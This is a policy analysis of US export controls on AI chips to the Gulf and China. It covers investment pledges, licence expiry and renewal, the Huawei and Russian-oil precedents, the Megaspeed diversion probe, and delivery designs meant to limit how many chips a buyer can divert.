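The White House (2025) said that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This supports a wider Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In return, Washington also agreed to make it easier for UAE funds to invest, which would mean faster CFIUS reviews. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

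Officials can check data centres in the United States by looking at building permits, power contracts and the sites themselves. It is harder to decide how much of each data centre to credit to the UAE. In a hypothetical case where MGX paid a tenth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, the UAE might claim the whole gigawatt, while a stricter official might allow 100 megawatts. The word "powerful" could also refer to either electricity or computing power, and newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

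Core42's own American sites would fall far short of matching the Abu Dhabi campus. The company is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, for a total of 80. The UAE Embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts to come online in 2026. Investments by MGX and other Emirati funds could make up the difference, depending on what officials count.

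BIS's July rule puts the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That figure almost certainly includes pledges, because direct investment from all foreign countries stood at less than $6 trillion at the end of 2024. If officials count pledges as investments, they can't monitor whether the promised money is actually invested.

None of the published terms automatically stops the chips if the investment does not arrive. The Commerce Department tied its November 2025 approvals to security and reporting, not investment, and the July rule does not make G42's status depend on investment either. Officials could delay licences for Humain or decline to renew G42's status in April 2027, but neither step would recover chips already delivered. It would be better to release chips in batches as American data centres opened, so that officials could withhold the next batch if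 the investment stalled. The governments' announcements describe no such schedule.

### Gulf funds as shareholders in AI developers

MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic. EnterpriseAM found that Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing for a stock market listing names no Gulf shareholder, because none holds the 5% stake that would require disclosure. Investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, so a fund could own a stake worth almost $75 billion without being named in the filing.

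The threshold can also hide how much related funds own together. If three Abu Dhabi funds each held 2%, their combined 6% would pass the 5% threshold, but the filing would normally name them only if one person controlled all three or they had agreed to act together. Anthropic knows its shareholders, and CFIUS can ask about them, so officials are better informed than the public. A small stake without special rights gives its owner little say over a developer, but it does give the owner an interest in the developer's success and the developer a reason to care about the owner's access to chips.

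State-owned companies can also attract customers for their chips by investing in AI developers. During the visit to Washington at which it won approval for its 35,000 chips, Humain said it had led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian developer of video models. Luma planned to move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia. An unnamed American customer is due to take 50 of the 84 megawatts that Humain announced in October. American customers leave less capacity for Chinese ones, but they also run American developers' work on a foreign state's machines.

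### One accountable owner

A state owner is much easier to hold responsible than the small distributors that have turned up in smuggling cases. A shell company in Malaysia can close overnight, whereas American officials know whom to call in the UAE. The UAE's leaders can order G42 to open a building for inspection or drop a customer, and if they refuse, Washington can restrict their investments in the United States.

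State-owned buyers also want more chips. Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years, more than 11 times the number approved for it in 2025, and would risk losing that supply if it sold a few on the grey market. At the price of H200 servers in China in late October 2026, 1,000 chips would fetch roughly $110 million, a trivial sum for a government that has promised to invest hundreds of billions. A Gulf state is therefore unlikely to smuggle chips for profit. The more serious risks are that it lets a favoured Chinese partner use them remotely, or that someone inside the company does so without permission.

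G42's conduct before the approvals supports this argument. It removed Huawei's equipment, accepted Microsoft's conditions and offered to let Washington see its clusters. But it did all this while it was asking for chips, so it had an obvious reason to behave well. Its conduct now that it can buy without a licence would be better evidence, though little about that is public.

### When the buyer has a government behind it

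Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42, advises the president on national security and chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. An Emirati official who reported that G42 was breaking its promises would be accusing one of the most powerful men in the country. BIS's officer in the UAE needs the cooperation of the same government, and G42 itself keeps the logs and screens the staff. American operators and Microsoft make monitoring more independent where they are present, but they also need the government's goodwill.

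A state can also bargain in ways that a private buyer can't. After the war with Iran began in 2026, Emirati officials went directly to the White House to ask for better access to American technology, according to the Wall Street Journal. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. BIS cited the UAE's help in the war and its work on export controls among the background reasons for the July rule. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a great partner against Iran doesn't show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

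Financial ties to the Trump family have made the decision more suspect. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.

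None of this proves that the payments secured the chips or that G42 has broken a condition. The case that diplomacy influenced the rule is much stronger, because BIS itself cited the UAE's military support in its reasoning. The fear that G42 would corrupt its own inspections has not been tested publicly. But if BIS found a breach, enforcement would need the support of an administration that depends on the UAE for military bases and investment. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points out that Emirati stakes in American AI developers, and the influence of Microsoft and Silver Lake in Washington, add to the pressure to keep supplying the chips.

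### Turning G42 into an American company

The requirement that G42 become a "U.S. company" might weaken both objections, depending on what the term means. The July rule doesn't explain it, and export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a clause. G42 could incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake to American investors, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about such a sale in September. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's status without restructuring.

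A genuine sale would affect monitoring much more than a Delaware registration. Registration would leave Tahnoon in charge and would not put G42's owners on the federal ownership register. A sale would give American shareholders control over the logs, the customer checks and the staff who run them. American law enforcement could also use a warrant to obtain the company's data wherever it was stored.

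That legal reach would damage G42's business. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power under their own legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch. Washington could get much of the monitoring benefit without a sale by requiring G42 to keep the Common Operating Picture running, open its customer records to BIS and admit inspectors without notice. If the confidential conditions already require this, publishing them would do little harm and would let outsiders judge G42's compliance.

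## Expiry dates, renewals and reimposition

If BIS doesn't renew G42's exemption in April 2027, the company will need licences for new chips but will keep those it has installed. An expiry date is therefore a stronger threat to a buyer still waiting for most of its chips than to one that already has them.

### How a permission ends

BIS licences usually last four years, but BIS can set another term. Some unofficial copies of the regulations, such as the one on Chan Robles, give an outdated term of 24 months. A licence for goods also has a limit on quantity or value, and ends early if the holder reaches it. The State Department's arms licences work the same way, according to eCFR's *Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*.

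If BIS gave the H200 licences the usual four years, those it approved by May 2026 will last until 2030, more than a year into the next president's term. Tencent had reportedly received only about 10,000 of the 150,000 chips in its quota by August.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "without notice" before either limit is reached, according to its *Revocation or suspension of licenses*. If the goods are already on their way, it can order the carrier to return or unload them, according to LegalFix's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*. An amendment to BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* made clear that a foreign-policy interest is enough, even without a violation. In May 2024 BIS revoked licences under which Intel and Qualcomm had been selling chips to Huawei. Huawei kept the chips it had already received.

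OFAC's general licences are often much shorter, at 30 to 180 days. Each replacement keeps the licence's number and takes the next letter, so outsiders can count the renewals. General License 128B, which covered petrol stations owned by the Russian oil company Lukoil, was the third version. OFAC issued it in December 2025 to run until 29 April 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* that Treasury extended relief for Lukoil in October, into 2027.

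Governments often add a wind-down period, in which companies can finish or cancel existing deals. BIS's remote access rule gave data centres already serving Chinese customers 90 days for a similar purpose. A wind-down protects companies that were acting lawfully until the rules changed, but the restricted buyer also learns how long it has left to collect goods.

Whether sanctions continue if nobody acts depends on how the law is written. When American relief expires, the restriction normally returns, whereas the European Union's listings of Russian companies and individuals lapse unless the member states renew them, usually every six months. A single government can therefore ask for something in return for its vote. In 2026 the EU removed two Russian billionaires from its list under pressure from France and Luxembourg, then extended all the other listings for three years to avoid more such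 disputes, according to Mondaq (2026).

| Permission | Length of terms | End date | What users must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BIS licence | Usually four years | Varies | Keep records, and report if the licence requires it |
| Huawei temporary licence | 90, 90, 90, 45, 45 and 90 days | Lapsed August 2020 | Keep a certificate for BIS |
| Russian oil already at sea | About 30 days, three times | Lapsed June 2026 | Keep records for OFAC |
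| Russian diesel | 180 days | April 2027 | Keep records for OFAC |
| Affiliates Rule suspension | One year, then two months | January 2027 | Keep ordinary export records |

### A suspension tied to a trade truce

The Affiliates Rule, which covers foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, had been in force for six weeks when its suspension began in November 2025. BIS wrote the rule, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. The licence requirements return automatically when the suspension ends, according to Paul Weiss (2025). This is a simple form of reimposition, or snapback, because BIS does not have to write a new rule or show that anyone has broken a promise.

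On 23 September 2026 Bessent said that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS had still published nothing by 28 October, with the suspension due to end on 9 November. BIS filed the extension on 5 November, six weeks after Bessent's statement. In the last weeks before the filing, companies had prepared for the suspended rule to return, although they expected that it would not.

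BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) is also unclear about the suspension's last day. The summary extends the suspension "through" 10 January, while the operative paragraph extends it "until" that date. A careful exporter would not rely on the suspension for a shipment on the 10th.

When Bessent announced that Washington was extending the truce, he said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other American agricultural products. BIS had said in 2025 that it would keep evaluating the security risks of unlisted affiliates during the pause, but it reported no findings in its extension notice and put off considering the public comments on the rule. The expiry date made officials review the deal, but they published nothing on whether blacklisted companies had spent the year buying American goods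 through subsidiaries.

China has set expiry dates of its own. On 9 November it extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States from 27 November to 27 January. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and China warned of countermeasures over the November chip rules. Washington therefore has reasons to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended that are unrelated to whether Chinese companies are evading the Entity List.

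Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the suspension is not a repeal and advises companies to update their ownership checks now. In late November the rule was still due to return in January, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Trump and Xi were expected to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

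### Huawei's six temporary licences

Days after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary general licence. This let suppliers keep existing phone networks running, send software updates to existing handsets and share research on security flaws. BIS mainly wanted to give more time to network operators that depended on Huawei's equipment, including small telephone companies in rural America. The licence did not cover parts for new Huawei products.

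BIS renewed the licence five times and let it lapse on 13 August 2020, almost 15 months after it began. A narrow permission for security research remained. BIS could change the terms when it renewed the licence. In August 2019 it removed permission to work with Huawei on technical standards for 5G networks, and made Huawei certify to the supplier that each transaction qualified. The supplier kept the certificate and had to produce it if BIS asked, but BIS did not automatically receive a count of what suppliers had sent.

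Huawei used the time to build up stocks and replace American products. Its inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion). It introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and expanded its app store to make up for the loss of Google's on new phones.

The temporary licence was probably not the main source of the stockpile, because it excluded parts for new products. Suppliers could also lawfully sell to Huawei without it. The American memory-chip maker Micron resumed some shipments in June 2019 after concluding that the restrictions did not cover them, and TSMC could keep making Huawei's own chip designs. BIS barred this production in May 2020 with a new foreign direct product rule, but gave foundries 120 days to finish chips already in production, and Huawei collected what it could before the September deadline.

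When TechInsights took apart a Huawei laptop that went on sale in December 2023, it found one of those chips, a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. The chip was left over from a wind-down period, but an inspector who came across the laptop might have suspected recent smuggling.

### Russian oil in 2026

The war with Iran closed much of the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 and pushed up energy prices. Washington responded by easing sanctions on Russian oil. General License 133, issued on 5 March, covered oil already on ships, but only if an Indian company bought it and unloaded it at an Indian port, according to Mondaq (2026). A week later, General License 134 allowed sales to other countries for 30 days if the oil had been loaded by 12 March. It applied even to oil on sanctioned tankers, according to Thompson Hine (2026).

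The loading date makes this kind of licence fairly easy to monitor, because port records and ship-tracking data can show when a tanker was loaded. The date is also meant to stop Russia from selling more oil in response. But when OFAC renewed the licence on 17 April, it moved the loading date to that day (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This made it legal to sell oil loaded between the two dates and rewarded anyone who had loaded a cargo in the hope of a renewal.

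The next renewal, on 18 May, kept the April loading date. It therefore added no new barrels, according to June Goh, an analyst at Sparta quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Treasury Reverses Course and Waives Sanctions on Russian Oil for Third Time*. Before both renewals, Bessent had said the licence would not be renewed, and each time it briefly expired before OFAC replaced it. On 17 June OFAC let the licence lapse, according to The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026).

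Senate Democrats estimated that the first waiver and high oil prices together brought Russia about $150 million a day, according to Kyiv Independent's *US again grants Russia oil sanctions waiver despite Treasury chief's repeated pledges*. Bessent replied that Russia had earned very little extra because its oil would have gone to China anyway. The Democrats' figure doesn't separate the waiver from the rise in prices, so it doesn't show how much Russia gained from the waiver alone. Bessent told Congress in June that he would prefer any further waivers to name particular countries, according to Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*. The Indian licence had done this, and officials could check it against one country's port and company records.

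General License 135, which OFAC issued on 9 October, is much looser than the 30-day licences, which covered only what was "ordinarily incident and necessary" to delivering a cargo. The new licence authorises transactions "related to" the sale, delivery or import of Russian diesel anywhere in the world until 7 April 2027. OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) contains no loading date, quantity limit or duty to report. It excludes only payments out of American bank accounts belonging to Russia's central bank, finance ministry or national wealth fund, and the banks that hold those accounts can easily enforce this. Under OFAC's general rules, traders must keep records for ten years and hand them over if OFAC asks.

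Trump said that Vladimir Putin had agreed to release up to 4.8 million tonnes of diesel, starting with 300,000 tonnes immediately, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call* (2026). Neither figure is in the licence, which sets no quota and would run until April even if Russia sent only the first 300,000 tonnes. Miyares (2026), in *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*, objects that the licence gives Russian exporters six months to win new buyers while doing little for American drivers. She adds that a 2022 law still bans Russian energy imports into the United States, so an American importer who relied on the licence could lose the cargo and the ship.

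A week later Trump waived most of the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which he had signed in September. The act would have imposed tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas. He waived it two days before those penalties were due to begin (Legal 500, *OFAC Update*, 2026). The only report the waiver needed was the president's own certification to Congress that it was in the national interest (Singh and Ward, *Trump waives many Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they were to take effect*, 2026). Miyares notes that Russia made no concession to Ukraine in exchange for either measure. Because the relief has no conditions, monitors have no breach to find, and it can be judged only by its effects on prices and Russian revenue.

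### The case for short terms

Supporters of short terms argue that officials rarely revoke a licence on their own initiative, because revocation is a hostile act that they have to justify to the exporter, the buyer and often the buyer's government. A licence can expire without any decision, so a buyer that wants to keep its supply has to give officials a reason to renew it.

Renewals can also improve a licence, as BIS showed when it tightened the Huawei terms. If H200 licences ran for six months, BIS could refuse to renew one until the buyer supplied an updated list of remote users, the serial numbers of its chips and evidence that the chips were still in place. BIS had approved 21 applications by May 2026, so renewing each licence twice a year would mean a manageable 42 reviews a year.

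But officials tend to renew. Huawei's licence faced six deadlines, and BIS renewed it at five of them. OFAC restored the Russian crude licence after two of its three deadlines, and BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule at its only deadline so far. In total, officials renewed or restored relief after eight of the ten deadlines. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, but they help explain why buyers might doubt a minister who promises that an extension will be the last.

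A buyer that expects renewal may still stockpile. If it sees an 80% chance of renewal at each deadline, a one-year term gives it an 80% chance of keeping its supply past the end of the year. With 90-day terms it faces four deadlines, and the chance falls to about 41% (0.8^4). Officials would probably renew short terms more readily than long ones, so the real difference should be smaller. Even so, a buyer on short terms has a reason to take as many chips as it can at the start. In the first three months of 2025, when Chinese companies feared that Washington would restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, they reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, and Washington restricted it in April.

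Delivery limits address stockpiling better than a longer licence term. If BIS approved 12,000 chips and let the exporter send 1,000 a month, a buyer that lost its licence after three months would have 3,000 chips. Without the monthly limit, it could have all 12,000. The January rule does not include a delivery schedule.

Short terms also make relief less effective. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade war, which found that American importers took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Companies that have found one have little reason to return to the old one because of a two-month extension. The research covers US imports, but a Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips is in a similar position, and renewable 90-day licences for Nvidia chips would be unlikely to persuade it to switch back.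 If Washington wants China to stay dependent on American technology, it needs terms long enough for buyers to plan around, which means giving up some of its leverage.

### What officials can take back

When a chip licence expires, further deliveries become illegal, but the chips already delivered keep working. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after BIS stopped sales of the H800 to China.

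Officials can still withhold spare parts, newer chip models and chips that the buyer has not received. Most of the H200s stored in Hong Kong were probably still unsold, and BIS could argue that it can order them back.

A cloud provider can end access in minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, within days of the EU sanctioning it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. The US government can't cut off access itself when the provider is a Malaysian company, and it may have to threaten the provider's own chip supply to make it drop the customer.

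Suppose a Chinese developer can either buy 1,000 H200s or rent them for 180 days, and that the chips last five years. If the licence ended after 180 days, the renter would have had at most 4.3 million chip-hours, while the buyer could keep the chips and use up to 43.8 million over their lifetime, about ten times as many. Renting therefore gives officials much more control, and for the same reason it is worth less to the developer as a concession.

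When a rental ends, the renter still keeps whatever it made with the chips. A developer that rented 1,000 H200s for six months would have more than enough chip-hours to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, and could download the weights before the contract ended. To prevent that, officials have to limit what the developer trains during the rental or bar it from taking the weights away.

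## How long it takes to detect a breach

Officials can refuse a renewal, revoke a licence or cut off a rental only once they learn that something is wrong. The verification delay is the time from a breach until officials have proved it and stopped further supply. Someone has to suspect the breach, officials have to prove it, and then they have to stop deliveries, and each step can be slow for its own reasons. More inspectors might help officials suspect a breach sooner, but they would not help if a department had the evidence and did not act on it.

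The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected smuggling, has an unusually full public timeline. Megaspeed placed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and American officials suspect that some of it went on to China. The company denies this, and no prosecutor had charged it by early December 2026. Because nobody has established a breach, the case can show how long officials take to investigate and act, but not how long a breach can go unnoticed.

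### Megaspeed from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | US departments |
| June 2024 | Start of purchases that reach $4.8 billion by February 2026 | Newspapers |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia | Newspapers |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own investigation | Newspapers |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | US departments |
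| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS checks the company's site | US departments |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead | US departments, without a date |
| February 2026 | End of eight months of further shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary | Newspapers |
| 13 November 2026 | Malaysia announces an investigation | Malaysia's trade ministry |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | US departments |

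The official dates come mainly from a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce published on 17 November. The departments said that "proactive monitoring" had turned up suspicious activity, and that BIS agents and Singaporean officers had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive during the June 2025 check. They did not mention any shipments after that month.

Newspapers, relying largely on unnamed officials, have reported what happened in between. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of New York Times reporting from October 2025, says that on the September 2024 visit the BIS official found Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes. Officials worried that someone could ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that other chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

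The Times also reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing, either from Nvidia or through other companies. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports Nvidia's response that Commerce had given it permission to ship. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, asked whether the "no sell" list covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary. RedState, a conservative American site, reported in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) that the departments had not addressed his question.

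Most of the trade may have come in the later shipments. The Times's 2025 report put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $2 billion over roughly the year from June 2024. Its later total was $4.8 billion up to February 2026, according to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026). If the Times counted both the same way, about $2.8 billion of hardware arrived after Nvidia had supposedly stopped selling to the company.

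As part of its defence, Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made several visits and reviews in six months and had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry later objected that its visits were routine and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared", as Malaysiakini's *Miti* reported. Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*). Whether that is true depends on what Nvidia believed about Speedmatrix after June 2025.

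### Suspicion came early and proof did not

If the newspapers' dates are right, a BIS official was inside the data centre about three months after the purchases began, which is quick for an agency with so few officers abroad. But two years later, officials had still not publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a CNN report that the Justice Department expected to charge people tied to the company soon, though such investigations can end without charges.

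Reuters reviewed the company's internal records of 110 transactions in 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion if deposits, loans and linked deals are all counted. Many involved Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit. The records do not confirm that any hardware reached China. Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026) reports that the news agency could not establish how many of the deals went through, who ended up using the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences.

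A machine found in the wrong country is strong evidence of a breach. In November 2026 a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips, which BIS has not licensed for China, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a sample it had delivered to a Malaysian customer about a year earlier, in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte could not say who had moved the rack. It asked the customer to explain and said it would stop supplying them if it confirmed a breach.

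BIS did not have to wait for proof of a crime before adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. A listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime, as Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out. The government only had to determine that the companies were acting against American security or foreign policy interests. It did so 17 months after the site check in June 2025, while the criminal case was still unfinished.

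### Why the listing took 17 months

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay, saying other agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*). This is only partly right. The committee that votes on additions also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, according to the Federal Register, so those departments could have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and a Commerce agency publishes the rule, so a reluctant chair may be able to keep a proposal from reaching a vote. The committee's votes are not public, and neither Bessent nor Commerce has said whether it voted on Megaspeed.

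The delay extended beyond Megaspeed. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, shortly before the trade truce with China began. Officials may have been holding back listings that would anger Beijing, in which case more evidence against Megaspeed would have made little difference. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national-security warnings.

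The criminal case may also have slowed Commerce's investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account of how the case changed hands. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed him to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to handle the case by the book, but some officials thought the contact could taint it. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

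Prosecutors have reason to want other agencies to pause their interviews. They need evidence that will stand up in court, and a second team of investigators can alert suspects or collect statements that conflict with those the prosecutors have gathered. But regulators can still impose supply controls while interviews are paused. BIS listed Megaspeed while the Justice Department's investigation was still running, so the criminal case cannot have ruled out a listing altogether.

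Investigators also depended on Nvidia for records of its sales. Commerce asked for them eight months after the reported visit to Malaysia, and prosecutors were still sending Nvidia subpoenas in late 2026. They treat the company as a witness, and it says it cooperates. But a seller's records cover only its own customers. The Malaysian government had even less information, and its trade minister publicly urged Nvidia to name its buyers in Malaysia and share what it knew about them.

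Singapore began investigating in February 2025 (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026), suspecting that servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere. Malaysia announced its own inquiry 21 months later (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026). American officials had reportedly shared their concerns with Malaysia after the September 2024 visit, but three days before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said that his ministry had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law and that no foreign authority had made a formal request. Evidently, a long time can pass after an informal warning between governments without a case being opened.

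The listing took effect as soon as Commerce had decided, before formal publication on 25 November. It covered seven companies, with a presumption of denial for licences, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). McGuire argued that it would barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips because BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers these chips. This seems the better reading for Nvidia's leading models, though the omission matters more for weaker products made abroad.

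### Chips at risk

A simple model gives a sense of what a delay costs:

chips at risk = monthly deliveries × delay in months, up to the quota

Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 chips a month and starts diverting them as soon as they arrive. A 3-month delay in detection puts 30,000 chips at risk, and a 17-month delay puts 170,000 at risk. A licence quota of 50,000 chips would reduce the 17-month figure to 50,000 but leave the 3-month figure unchanged.

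These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate what Megaspeed received or diverted, but the monthly rate is realistic in size. Purchases of $2.8 billion over eight months come to $350 million a month, or nearly 9,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. The relevant delay ends when deliveries stop, which may be before the official decision. If Megaspeed's last purchases were in February 2026, the supply lasted eight months after the site check, not 17.

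A quota can make faster detection less useful. At 10,000 chips a month, cutting the delay from 17 months to 6 would stop 110,000 chips from reaching a buyer with no quota. It would stop none if the buyer had a quota of 50,000, which would be used up after five months. Officials who can't act within five months therefore gain more from a smaller quota than from a somewhat faster investigation.

The model pessimistically assumes that the buyer diverts every new chip, which few diverters would do. But it is too optimistic in leaving out chips that arrived before the buyer began to cheat, since the buyer can divert those too. A quota also limits only the company that holds it, so a buyer with a second company and a second licence has two quotas.

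Counting chips also understates the effect of a long delay, because chips that arrive early have longer to work. With steady deliveries, the computing time that builds up is roughly:

chip-months = ½ × monthly deliveries × (delay in months)²

If a developer receives 10,000 chips a month, it accumulates 45,000 chip-months of computing when a breach is detected after 3 months, and about 1.4 million when detection takes 17. Computing time is 32 times as large in the second case, although the delay is less than six times as long. The quota of 50,000 chips would cut the 17-month total only by about half, because the chips delivered in the first five months would keep running for the next twelve.

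### Training runs and licence terms

DeepSeek's training run for V3 would have taken about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. A developer could finish a similar run within a 3-month delay, and nine in a row within 17 months. Larger runs need not take longer if the developer adds chips. At a third of full speed, 10,000 H200s would reach 10^25 operations, the current threshold for the ban on American investment, in about five weeks. A run ten times that size on 30,000 H200s would take nearly four months, so officials who acted within three months could interrupt it if the developer was renting the chips.

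Licence terms are often shorter than the time it takes to establish a breach. If a buyer started diverting in the first month of a six-month licence and officials needed 17 months to establish it, they would have to decide on renewals after 6 and 12 months with no evidence against the buyer. They would probably approve both, although they could infer very little from a clean record that an honest buyer would also have. G42's exemption in the United Arab Emirates runs for just under nine months. On Megaspeed's timetable, BIS would have to decide whether to extend the exemption before it could establish a breach that began in the first week.

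If officials took 17 months to detect a breach of a four-year licence, they would still have 31 months in which to revoke it, but the buyer would already have received 17 months of deliveries. A shorter licence helps only if the buyer has to supply fresh evidence to renew it.

### Instalments, deposits and automatic holds

If chips are delivered in instalments, each shipment can depend on a check of the previous one. BIS could license 50,000 chips in five batches of 10,000 and release each batch only after an inspector had found the previous one in place. If the inspector always noticed diversion, a buyer that cheated from the start would get one batch, even if the criminal case took years. If each check had a 50% chance of catching the diversion, the buyer would get about 19,400 chips on average instead of 50,000.

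That average assumes each check has an independent chance of catching a breach. A buyer that fooled one inspector by leaving boxed chips in place until he had gone could probably fool the next one too. The checks also delay deliveries to honest buyers. If each check took two months, the last batch would arrive eight months after the first, compared with four months under monthly deliveries.

Delivering chips in instalments stops working at the last batch, when officials have nothing left to withhold. A patient buyer could pass every check and then divert all 50,000 chips. If the buyer had paid a deposit, it would still stand to lose that money for breaking the conditions after the final delivery. A bank could hold the deposit as it would an escrow payment. This trade already involves large deposits. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes billions of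 dollars in refundable deposits in Megaspeed's dealings with Apex.

The deposit would have to be large. At the Chinese prices of late October 2026, a buyer that had paid $300,000 for an eight-chip H200 server could resell it for about $900,000. On a batch of 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers, it would gain $750 million. If it had an even chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $1.5 billion, four times the purchase price of the servers, to make cheating unprofitable. Few honest buyers would accept that. If chips became less scarce and the profit on resale fell to 10% of the purchase price, a deposit of $75 million, or a fifth of that price, would be enough. Deposits are therefore weakest when smuggling is most profitable, although buyers' fear of losing future supply would let officials ask for a smaller deposit.

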